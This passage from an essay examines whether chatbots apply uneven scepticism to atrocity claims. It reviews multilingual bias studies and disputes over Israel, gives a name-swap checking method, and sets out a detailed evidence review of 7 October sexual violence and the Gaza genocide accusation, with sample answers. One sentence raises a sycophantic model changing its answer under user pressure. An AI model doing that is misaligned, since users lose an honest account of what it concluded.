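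A small rerun on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, had a result in the same direction. The closest thing to a replication on current models is Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures opinions. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (wholly pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (wholly pro-Russian), the balance was about −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian.

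The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but the strength of the lean varied. It was weakest, at −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin notes that country's military ties with Russia. Another possible explanation is that the models barely understand Sango and may have given middling scores to everything, which would also pull the balance towards zero. Software produced and checked the translations, and they were not independently validated.

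Most of the statements concerned motives, justification and peace terms, which people can dispute while agreeing on the facts. A test by the Policy Genome project came closer to atrocity claims. According to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews report *Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026), the project asked six chatbots seven questions, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged. The four Western chatbots were mostly reliable. DeepSeek did well in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers, presumably two of the seven. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, began to answer the Bucha question correctly in English, then replaced its answer with a statement that it couldn't respond. That looks like a filter acting on the model's output rather than a gap in what the model had learned.

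On some tasks, the language of the prompt makes little difference. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models score the political development of five countries in English and in each country's language, and the scores barely changed. This may be because the models often reasoned in English whatever the language of the prompt.

The wording of a request can affect a model's answer more than the language does. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and democracy, in 16 languages. They measured where each model's "neutral" text fell between its own arguments for and against. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, but 88% of all the variation came from how the researchers phrased the request. So if someone posts one answer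 in Arabic and one in Hebrew as proof of bias, the two may differ no more than answers to two phrasings in Hebrew would. The researchers also found no fixed lean for each language, so a developer can't correct every Arabic answer by the same amount.

### Victims who appear less often in the text

A model can also be unevenly sceptical without favouring anyone, because its training data contains far more about some victims than others. Ulloa and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of web content is in English and 0.12% is in Khmer.

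For *High-Risk Memories* (2026), Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The answers date from September 2023, so the accuracy rates are weak evidence about current products. No chatbot gave answers that fully matched what historians have established more than about half the time in any language. Bard was almost twice as likely to be wrong in Russian as in English or Ukrainian.

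Differences in how chatbots treat groups of victims may have persisted even if their error rates have changed. Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of general questions about the Holocaust correctly in English. They did worse on less famous massacres of Jews, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv, and tended to be least accurate about atrocities against Ukrainians. Makhortykh and colleagues also found that the use of moralising phrases such as "dark chapter in history" varied with the language and the victims. Calling one massacre "horrific" and giving only the date of another suggests that one group's deaths matter more. The researchers asked each question only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

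*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) covered eight free chatbots in 2025. Experts graded the chatbots' short descriptions of 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.1, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico averaged about 3.9 or below. These differences are small and could partly reflect some experts grading more strictly than others, since they specialised in different regions.

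The wording of the answers reveals more than the scores. On West Papua, an Indonesian region with a long-running independence movement, chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and left out much of what local and specialist reports allege about the security forces. On Peru, which had the lowest balance score (3.38), they described the truth commission's findings on the internal armed conflict but said less about the people who still deny or dispute them.

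Dragomir and colleagues think the amount of accessible documentation explains much of the difference in how well chatbots describe countries. Wealth alone doesn't explain it. The chatbots gave detailed accounts of police raids on gay Egyptians and of forced medical examinations, which human rights groups have documented for decades, and France did nearly as badly as Peru on balance.

If so, some of the chatbots' caution about West Papua is justified, but their vagueness isn't. A reader can't learn from the word "tensions" who allegedly killed whom, or that the evidence is limited because outsiders have little access.

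### Two opposite complaints

Some critics say that models excuse atrocities by Western countries' allies, while others say that models accuse the same allies too readily. Both complaints mostly concern Israel. The accusations from the Gaza war need separate treatment, but the quality of the evidence for bias can be judged on its own.

*A Critical Analysis of Value Misalignment in Contemporary LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the first complaint. It contrasts a model's plain "yes" on whether the Holocaust was genocide with a reply that Israel's treatment of Palestinians is "a complex legal and political question". The post doesn't name the model or include transcripts, and its second experiment is only a prediction. The comparison is also poor, because decades of trials and archival research have settled the question about the Holocaust. A better comparison would be with another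 recent accusation on which no court had ruled. Before November 2026, for example, calling Myanmar's killings genocide while requiring a court ruling for every other country would have needed justification.

One person replying to the post wrote that GPT acknowledged a genocide "when pressed". That doesn't show what the model had concluded beforehand, since a sycophantic model would also change its answer under pressure. Egyptian Streets' *Why do ChatGPT and Gemini refuse to condemn Israel* (2024) offers a closer comparison, between the language chatbots used about Israel and about Russia's war in Ukraine, but the products it covers are now more than two years old.

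The country swaps offer better evidence for part of this complaint. Across the seven models, 171 pairs of answers treated Israel better than Iran and 22 did the reverse. The United States was treated better than China in 154 pairs and worse in 48. Some of this difference may come from the judge, because in a smaller sample the share of lopsided pairs favouring Israel over Iran fell from 87% to 64% when the judge couldn't see the names. Between Israel and Palestine the count was 102 to 75, but a differently worded judging prompt reversed the result, so the test doesn't support a claim of bias either way.

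On the other side, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked four models how far they agreed with various statements and collected 34,400 responses. ADL's *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude showed significant anti-Israel bias, particularly about the war with Hamas, and that the models refused questions about Israel more often than questions on other topics. Refusals could shield Israel from criticism or deny it a defence, so they don't show which side the models favoured.

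ADL's strongest evidence compares two claims that differ only in who is blamed. Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds* reports that all four models completely rejected the claim that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks, scoring 4 out of 4. When the claim blamed "the Jews", the average was 3.02, or "somewhat disagree". Both claims are false, so no difference in evidence can explain the gap. However, this comparison concerns prejudice against Jews, not how models weigh accusations against Israel's army. On those accusations, ADL's announcement gives no matched question about another country's war.

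Meta objected that people usually ask models open questions instead of asking them to choose from a scale. The models are also old. Fox Business' *ADL issues 'urgent call' alleging anti-Israel bias* lists them as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3-8B.

The Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* argues that chatbots accuse Israel too readily because they rely on Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds. Its evidence is largely what the chatbots said when reporters asked which sources they used. A chatbot can't normally see its conversations with other users, so ChatGPT's ranking of the outlets it had cited "in the past month" was probably a guess. Counting the links in a few hundred real answers would have given much stronger evidence.

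The newspaper also objects that ChatGPT called the evidence of genocide in Gaza strong, though ChatGPT also said that no court had issued a binding ruling on the question. Whether ChatGPT was too quick to call the evidence strong depends on the evidence itself and on what it would have said about another country with a similar case against it. Neither camp has published a comparison of its answers about such countries. Both camps could be right, about different models or different phrasings of the question.

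### How to check an answer

Anyone who suspects uneven scepticism can test for it in four steps.

1. Swap the names. Give the model a summary of the evidence, tell it to assume that the summary is accurate, and ask for its conclusion. Then exchange the parties and ask again. If the event is famous, use invented names in both versions, because the model may recognise it and answer from memory.

2. Repeat the question in another language, preferably each party's own, and reword it several times in each. If the answers differ no more between languages than between rewordings, the language probably isn't the cause.

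3. Compare the hedges part by part. Two answers can agree on the legal label while one says that soldiers "killed" people and the other says that people "died".

4. Ask whether a difference in evidence explains what remains. If it does, the answer should mention that evidence. If it doesn't, change the wording.

During a conversation, an assistant can reread its draft with the names swapped, but it can't run dozens of tests. Developers can run those tests before they release a model.

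Suppose a user asks about massacres in the Tigray war, and an assistant drafts this: "Eritrean soldiers killed more than 100 civilians in Axum. There are also allegations that a Tigrayan youth group was involved in deaths in Mai Kadra." The joint UN–Ethiopian investigation applied the same standard of proof to both massacres, which happened in the same month. It concluded that the youth group had killed more than 200 civilians from the Amhara ethnic group in Mai Kadra, a town in western Tigray.

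If the names were swapped, the draft would state the killings in Mai Kadra as fact and mention only "allegations" of involvement in "deaths" in Axum. Anyone who had read the investigators' report would immediately notice the problem. Asking the same question in Amharic and Tigrinya might show whether the assistant's sources emphasise different victims.

| Part | Axum | Mai Kadra | Does the evidence explain the difference? |
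|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "killed" | "deaths" | No. The investigators found that attackers had killed civilians in both towns. |
| Scale | "more than 100" | No figure | No. The investigators gave a figure for each. |
| Perpetrator | "Eritrean soldiers" | "allegations" of involvement | Only slightly. Ethiopian prosecutors accused an ally over Axum, while Ethiopian officials who blamed Tigrayans were accusing an enemy. |

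The small difference in the last row doesn't justify the word "allegations", because the UN investigators had no such interest and reached the same conclusion. A better answer would be: "Eritrean soldiers killed more than 100 civilians in Axum in November 2020. Earlier that month, a Tigrayan youth group killed more than 200 Amhara civilians in Mai Kadra, and attackers later killed Tigrayans there in revenge. Eritrea denies the killings in Axum, and Tigray's leaders denied responsibility for those in Mai Kadra."

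## Two accusations from one war, answered by the same rules

The killings in Axum and Mai Kadra are fairly easy to treat evenly because the same investigators applied the same standard to both. The war that began on 7 October 2023 led to two accusations that are harder to treat evenly. One is that Hamas and other Palestinian attackers committed sexual violence during that day's attack on Israel and against hostages afterwards. The other is that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Different bodies investigated the two accusations with different access, and each accused party says the investigators relied on its enemy.

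### Sexual violence on and after 7 October

Pramila Patten, the UN special representative on sexual violence in conflict, visited Israel in early 2024 at its government's invitation. The UN (2024) reports that her team interviewed 34 people, held 33 meetings with Israeli institutions, and reviewed more than 5,000 photographs and about 50 hours of footage. The team tried to interview survivors of sexual violence committed during the attack, but none came forward.

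The team used a different standard for each of its two main findings. It found "clear and convincing information" that captors had subjected hostages to rape and sexualised torture. For the attack, it found reasonable grounds to believe that sexual violence had occurred in several places, including rape in at least three: the Nova music festival and its surroundings, Road 232, and Kibbutz Re'im. DW reports that the hostage finding drew on first-hand accounts from released hostages. In most of the incidents at those three places, the attackers had killed the victims.

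The team could not confirm reported rapes at Kibbutz Kfar Azza or the Nahal Oz military base, and found no clear pattern of genital mutilation. It did find a pattern across several sites of victims, mostly women, who were fully or partly naked, bound and shot. It treated this as circumstantial evidence that may indicate sexual violence.

At least two widely reported stories from Kibbutz Be'eri were unfounded. In one, attackers had supposedly cut open a pregnant woman and stabbed her fetus. The other was based on the discovery of a girl's body, partly undressed and apart from her family. The UN's *Mission report* (2024) explains that a bomb squad had moved the bodies. Untrained volunteers had also misread injuries, and rescuers had prioritized recovering and burying the dead over collecting forensic evidence. These errors are good reasons to reject the two stories, but they don't undermine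 separate evidence from the festival or from hostages.

Patten's visit was not a full investigation. The Nightly's *UN team says rape likely occurred during Hamas attack* reports that her team thought one would be needed to establish the scale of the violence and who had committed specific acts.

A separate UN commission of inquiry, set up in 2021 to investigate all sides in Israel and the Palestinian territories, also examined the attack. In June 2024 it reported that Israel had answered none of its six requests for information and access. It found signs of sexual violence at several sites but could not independently verify accounts of rape. It also found no credible evidence that the attackers had orders to commit sexual violence.

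More evidence has appeared since. In July 2025 the Dinah Project, a group of Israeli legal experts, published a report that drew on accounts from 15 former hostages and a survivor of an attempted rape at the festival. In May 2026 The Civil Commission, an Israeli non-profit, published *Silenced No More*, based on more than 10,000 photographs and video segments and over 430 testimonies and interviews. In it, Elkayam-Levy, Israeli-Amarant and colleagues conclude that sexual violence was systematic and integral to the attack. The people interviewed include experts and relatives as well as witnesses, and some may also have spoken to the Dinah Project. The Civil Commission also exists to document Hamas's crimes and challenge their denial, so an assistant should attribute its conclusion that the violence was systematic.

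In 2025, six former hostages, three women and three men, publicly alleged sexual violence. The UN's *Conflict-related sexual violence* (2026) says the UN could not verify the allegations because Israel denied access to UN investigators. Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, disputes this and says UN representatives were invited but "chose not to come", according to The Standard's *Israel Russia added to UN blacklist on sexual violence in conflicts*.

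An assistant may find conflicting accounts of the standard of proof. In a press release, the UN (2025) applied "reasonable grounds" to the hostages and "clear and convincing information" to the attack, the reverse of what Patten's team had announced. The release doesn't explain the change, which may be a drafting error. It also mentions sexual violence in at least six locations, which is compatible with the earlier finding of rape in at least three. An assistant should cite Patten's original wording and rely on the evidence behind it.

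Hamas denies that its fighters committed rape. It called Patten's report baseless and said she had relied on Israeli institutions and witnesses chosen by Israel, without testimony from victims. This objection had some merit regarding the attack, since her team interviewed no surviving victims of sexual violence from that day. It is much weaker regarding the hostages, several of whom have now described their abuse publicly. Patten's team also rejected two stories that had helped Israel's case, which it probably would not have done if it were merely repeating Israeli claims.

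### The commission's genocide finding

On 16 September 2025 the same commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide against the Palestinians in Gaza. An assistant should attribute this conclusion to the commission rather than to "the UN" because, as *Israel slams as 'distorted and false' UN probe on Gaza 'genocide'* notes, the commission does not speak for the organisation as a whole.

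The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) covers events up to 31 July 2025. It finds that Israeli forces committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing, causing serious harm, imposing destructive living conditions and preventing births. The finding on preventing births concerns a tank shell that hit Gaza's main fertility clinic and destroyed the reproductive material stored there. Israel's military said it did not know of the strike and did not deliberately target such clinics.

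The commission used both officials' statements and soldiers' conduct to establish intent. Yoav Gallant, then defence minister, announced a complete siege on 9 October 2023 and spoke of fighting "human animals". President Isaac Herzog said that an entire nation was responsible for the Hamas-led attack. The commission also cited the blocking of aid, the destruction of hospitals and what it considered the deliberate shooting of children. It said the goal of defeating Hamas could not explain these acts.

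Some of these statements have more than one plausible reading. The day after announcing the siege, Gallant called Hamas fighters "human animals". The commission concluded that his first remark still referred to everyone in Gaza because he had made it while cutting off their supplies. Herzog later said that many Palestinians were innocent, which the commission dismissed as an attempt to deflect responsibility. Someone who accepts the commission's readings of both men will find the case for genocidal intent considerably stronger than someone who doesn't.

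The commission also described its standard of proof inconsistently. In paragraph 7 it adopts "reasonable grounds to conclude", but in paragraph 220 it finds genocidal intent in officials' statements "on the basis of fully conclusive evidence", the standard of the International Court of Justice. Marko Milanovic called this internally contradictory. He thought the commission had applied the lower standard, as it was entitled to do, and had probably borrowed the court's language to forestall criticism.

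The commission applied both "reasonable grounds" and "fully conclusive evidence" to its finding on intent. In paragraph 238, it concluded "on reasonable grounds" that Israeli leaders had genocidal intent, so it did not reserve the lower standard for the acts and the higher one for intent. Middle East Eye repeated the phrase "fully conclusive evidence" in its coverage. An assistant should report the finding as one of reasonable grounds, because a fact-finding body can't make its conclusion equivalent to a judgment by using a court's vocabulary. The confusion over labels doesn't change the strength of the evidence.

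### Israel's answer and the specialists

Israel's foreign ministry called the report "distorted and false" and said it relied entirely on "Hamas falsehoods", according to The Times of Israel's *Foreign Ministry*. The ministry called the three commissioners Hamas proxies, accused them of antisemitism and demanded the commission's abolition. One of them, Miloon Kothari, had said in 2022 that a "Jewish lobby" largely controlled social media, and later apologised. The ministry also said the commissioners had ignored a study by the Begin-Sadat Center for Strategic Studies, an Israeli research institute, that disputed the genocide allegations.

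The ministry's claim about sources is too broad, since the commission relied heavily on public statements by Israeli leaders. Israel's point about missing evidence is stronger. The commission did not see Israeli targeting records or question commanders, which matters for judging intent, but that is largely because Israel refused to co-operate. An assistant should check the figures that the Begin-Sadat study disputes, regardless of who published the study.

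Israel says it was fighting in self-defence to destroy Hamas's military and governing capabilities and bring the hostages home. It also says that it warned civilians to leave combat zones, let aid in and followed the laws of war, and that Hamas fought from among civilians.

Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, and two Israeli groups, B'Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights Israel, reached the same conclusion in July 2025. The International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution to the same effect that August. About 28% of its members voted and 86% of those were in favor, so roughly a quarter of the membership voted for it. The historian Omer Bartov, who in November 2023 had seen no proof of genocide, later concluded that it was taking place.

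Other specialists disagree. The historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf argue that the accusation misdescribes a war against an enemy that hides among civilians. The Anti-Defamation League also rejects the accusation. Opinio Juris' *Genocidal Intent in Armed Conflict* (2025) describes the lawyer Stefan Talmon's view that the only-reasonable-inference test requires genocidal intent to be the perpetrator's only intent. On that reading, the charge would fail if there was a genuine aim of defeating Hamas. Amnesty and the commission both rejected this interpretation.

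The Myanmar judgment of November 2026 largely settled that legal dispute against Talmon. Marieke de Hoon, a professor of international criminal law, told Reuters that the judges had rejected the idea that a military objective rules out genocidal intent. Yuval Shany said the judgment gave South Africa "more avenues to argue for genocide" in its case against Israel. AsiaOne's *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026) reports both comments and also quotes Thinc, a think tank funded by pro-Israeli groups. Thinc believes the Court lowered the threshold for proving intent, with serious consequences for Western armies.

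But the judgment does not decide whether Israel's leaders had that intent. Many of the deaths in Gaza came from air strikes, and a military explanation is harder to rule out for those than for the killing by Myanmar's soldiers of people already under their control. Israel's accusers, however, can point to a long siege and many public statements by senior Israeli leaders.

### South Africa v. Israel

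South Africa sued Israel at the International Court of Justice on 29 December 2023. The Court issued three interim orders in 2024 requiring Israel to prevent genocidal acts and allow aid into Gaza. In the first order, the judges decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, and that this right was at risk. Many people took this to mean that the Court had found the genocide accusation itself plausible, a misreading that Joan Donoghue, its president at the time, corrected in a BBC interview.

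The parties are still submitting written arguments. Israel asked for more time, partly because of what it called evidentiary problems in South Africa's first submission (ICJ, 2025). It filed its reply in March 2026 and objected that the Court had no jurisdiction. South Africa now has until 22 November 2027 to respond, and Israel then has until 22 May 2029, according to SAnews' *Presidency notes latest ICJ order in South Africa’s genocide case against Israel*. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* reports that South Africa asked for this second round, while Israel argued that it was unnecessary.

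The outcome is hard to predict. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, argues that the Myanmar judgment makes the legal case against Israel considerably stronger but may make the Court more cautious about Israel. Milanovic notes that the judges on the bench are also changing. The Court will also have to decide how far obeying the laws of war answers a charge of genocide. As *Awful but Lawful?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains, the Court said in an earlier case that an act lawful under those rules might still breach another obligation.

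### The evidence side by side

On 21 November 2024, the same International Criminal Court judges applied the same standard to both sides when they issued three arrest warrants. They found reasonable grounds to believe that Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, was responsible for crimes including rape and other sexual violence, and they described the sexual abuse of hostages. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Gallant were responsible for using starvation as a method of warfare and for crimes against humanity, including murder. The Prosecutor had not requested genocide charges. The court closed Deif's case after confirming his death. Israel rejects the accusations and the court's jurisdiction.

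| Part and accusation | Best finding | Standard | Main objection | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event:** sexual violence | Rape in at least three places, and abuse of hostages | Reasonable grounds for the attack; clear and convincing for hostages | Patten's team interviewed no surviving victims from the attack | "Attackers raped people, and captors sexually abused hostages." |
| **Event:** Gaza | Mass killing and severe deprivation | Named records and surveys for deaths; reasonable grounds for starvation as a war crime | Israel says it targeted Hamas and let aid in | "Tens of thousands died, many of them civilians, and people went hungry." |
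| **Scale:** sexual violence | No reliable total | None | Many victims are dead and forensic evidence is lost | "Nobody knows how many victims there were." |
| **Scale:** Gaza | About 75,000 recorded deaths by December 2026 | No legal standard; independent checks | The count includes fighters and is probably incomplete | "About 75,000 recorded deaths, including fighters." |
| **Perpetrator:** sexual violence | Hamas-led attackers and captors | Reasonable grounds | Investigators often can't tell which group was responsible | "Members of Hamas or other armed groups." |
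| **Perpetrator:** Gaza | Israeli forces, for most of the killing | Largely undisputed | Israel blames Hamas for endangering civilians | "Israeli forces killed most of them." |
| **Intent:** sexual violence | The Civil Commission says it was a deliberate tactic | No stated legal standard adopted here | The UN commission found no credible evidence of orders | "Investigators disagree about whether it was planned." |
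| **Intent:** Gaza | The UN commission says leaders meant to destroy the group | Reasonable grounds | Israel says it meant to defeat Hamas and free hostages | "A UN commission found genocidal intent, which Israel denies." |
| **Label:** sexual violence | War crime and crime against humanity | Reasonable grounds, in Deif's warrant | Deif died before any trial | "Rape in war is a war crime, but no international court has convicted anyone." |
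| **Label:** Gaza | Genocide | Reasonable grounds | No court has ruled, and specialists disagree about intent | "A UN commission called it genocide. The case is pending." |

The word "systematic" can cause confusion in the first accusation. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, but the rapes within it don't have to be systematic. An assistant can therefore doubt that commanders planned the sexual violence and still think it meets the legal definition.

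### Two model answers

If a user asks whether Hamas committed rape on 7 October, an assistant could answer:

"Yes, Hamas-led attackers raped people on 7 October 2023, and captors in Gaza sexually abused some hostages. A UN team found clear and convincing information about the hostages, and reasonable grounds to believe that rape occurred in at least three places during the attack. Investigators often can't tell which armed group was responsible, and nobody knows how many victims there were. Hamas denies the accusation and says the UN team relied on witnesses chosen by Israel. An Israeli commission concluded that the violence was systematic, but a UN commission found no credible evidence of orders. Evidence from more survivors, or captured orders, could settle that question."

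If a user asks whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza, it could answer:

Israeli forces have killed tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza since the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, many of them civilians, and Israel's restrictions on aid contributed to severe hunger. Whether this was genocide depends on whether Israel's leaders meant to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group. A UN commission found reasonable grounds to conclude that they did, and Amnesty International agrees. Israel denies this and says it was fighting to defeat Hamas and free hostages. Specialists disagree about intent, and the International Court of Justice is unlikely to rule before 2029. Israeli orders and cabinet records could show what the leaders intended.

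### Checking the answers against each other

The first answer begins with "Yes" and the second doesn't because the first user asked whether an act took place, while the second asked about a legal label that depends on intent. The difference could look like bias, but the answers treat comparable claims the same way. They state as fact both the rapes and the closest match, the killing of civilians in Gaza. They attribute both the claim of genocidal intent and the closest match, the claim that Hamas planned the sexual violence.

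An assistant's answer about genocide in Gaza can also be compared with its answer on whether the 7 October attack was itself genocide, a question the UN commission expressly left for later analysis. An assistant that answers "yes" about the attack and "disputed" about Gaza, or the other way round, would have to show that the evidence of intent is stronger in the case where it answers "yes". Swapping the parties' names in the two answers is a quick way to spot such a difference.

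The second answer gives a rough death toll, while the first gives no number of victims. Outsiders have checked the names of Gaza's recorded dead, but no comparable list exists for sexual violence, which survivors often don't report and which can be hard to detect on a burned body. The missing number is therefore no reason to call the rapes "alleged".

The first answer omits the false stories from Be'eri. If the assistant volunteered them, it should also tell the second user about mistaken claims against Israel, such as the early reports about al-Ahli hospital. Neither set of errors changes the main finding, so a short answer can omit both. If the user asks about the pregnant woman, the assistant should say plainly that the story was unfounded.

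Israel's refusal to co-operate affects the two accusations differently. Israel is the accused over Gaza, so the missing military records shouldn't count in its favour, just as Myanmar's didn't. On the sexual violence, Israel is on the accusing side, and Hamas had no control over what Israel withheld. The refusal leaves some of these allegations unverified, which an assistant shouldn't treat as evidence against Hamas or as proof that the allegations are false.

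If a user asks about sexual violence in the war generally, an answer that covers only Hamas would be one-sided. In its 2026 report, the UN verified sexual violence by Israeli forces against 31 Palestinians, including the rape or gang rape of nine. Most of the violations occurred in detention. Israel called its addition to the UN's list of suspected perpetrators an attempt to create a "fake symmetry" with Hamas. An assistant can report both sets of findings without implying that they are equal in scale.

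### Where reviewers would still disagree

The later testimony, the photographs and the witnesses at several sites seem to justify saying without qualification that attackers raped people on 7 October, though not that every reported incident occurred. Some reviewers would still want to add "very probably", because Patten's standard for the attack was only reasonable grounds.

Reviewers will disagree more about the genocide answer. One who finds the leaders' statements unambiguous may think that "specialists disagree" makes a strong case look weak. Another may object that the answer names two bodies that support the accusation and no specialist who rejects it. The assistant could add Goda and Herf, but it should not choose names merely to make the lists equal. It also should not count Amnesty and the commission as fully independent confirmations, since both relied on many of the same events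 and speeches.

If the user asks for the assistant's own view, it could say that the evidence of genocidal intent is substantial but an important alternative remains. Israel's leaders may have pursued Hamas with little regard for civilian life, or wanted to drive Palestinians out, without intending to destroy them as a group. Either could involve grave crimes. Israel rejects both descriptions, and the UN commission thinks neither fully explains the siege and the shooting of children. Reviewers who agree about what happened in Gaza could still give very different probabilities for genocide, depending on how much weight they give those two facts.
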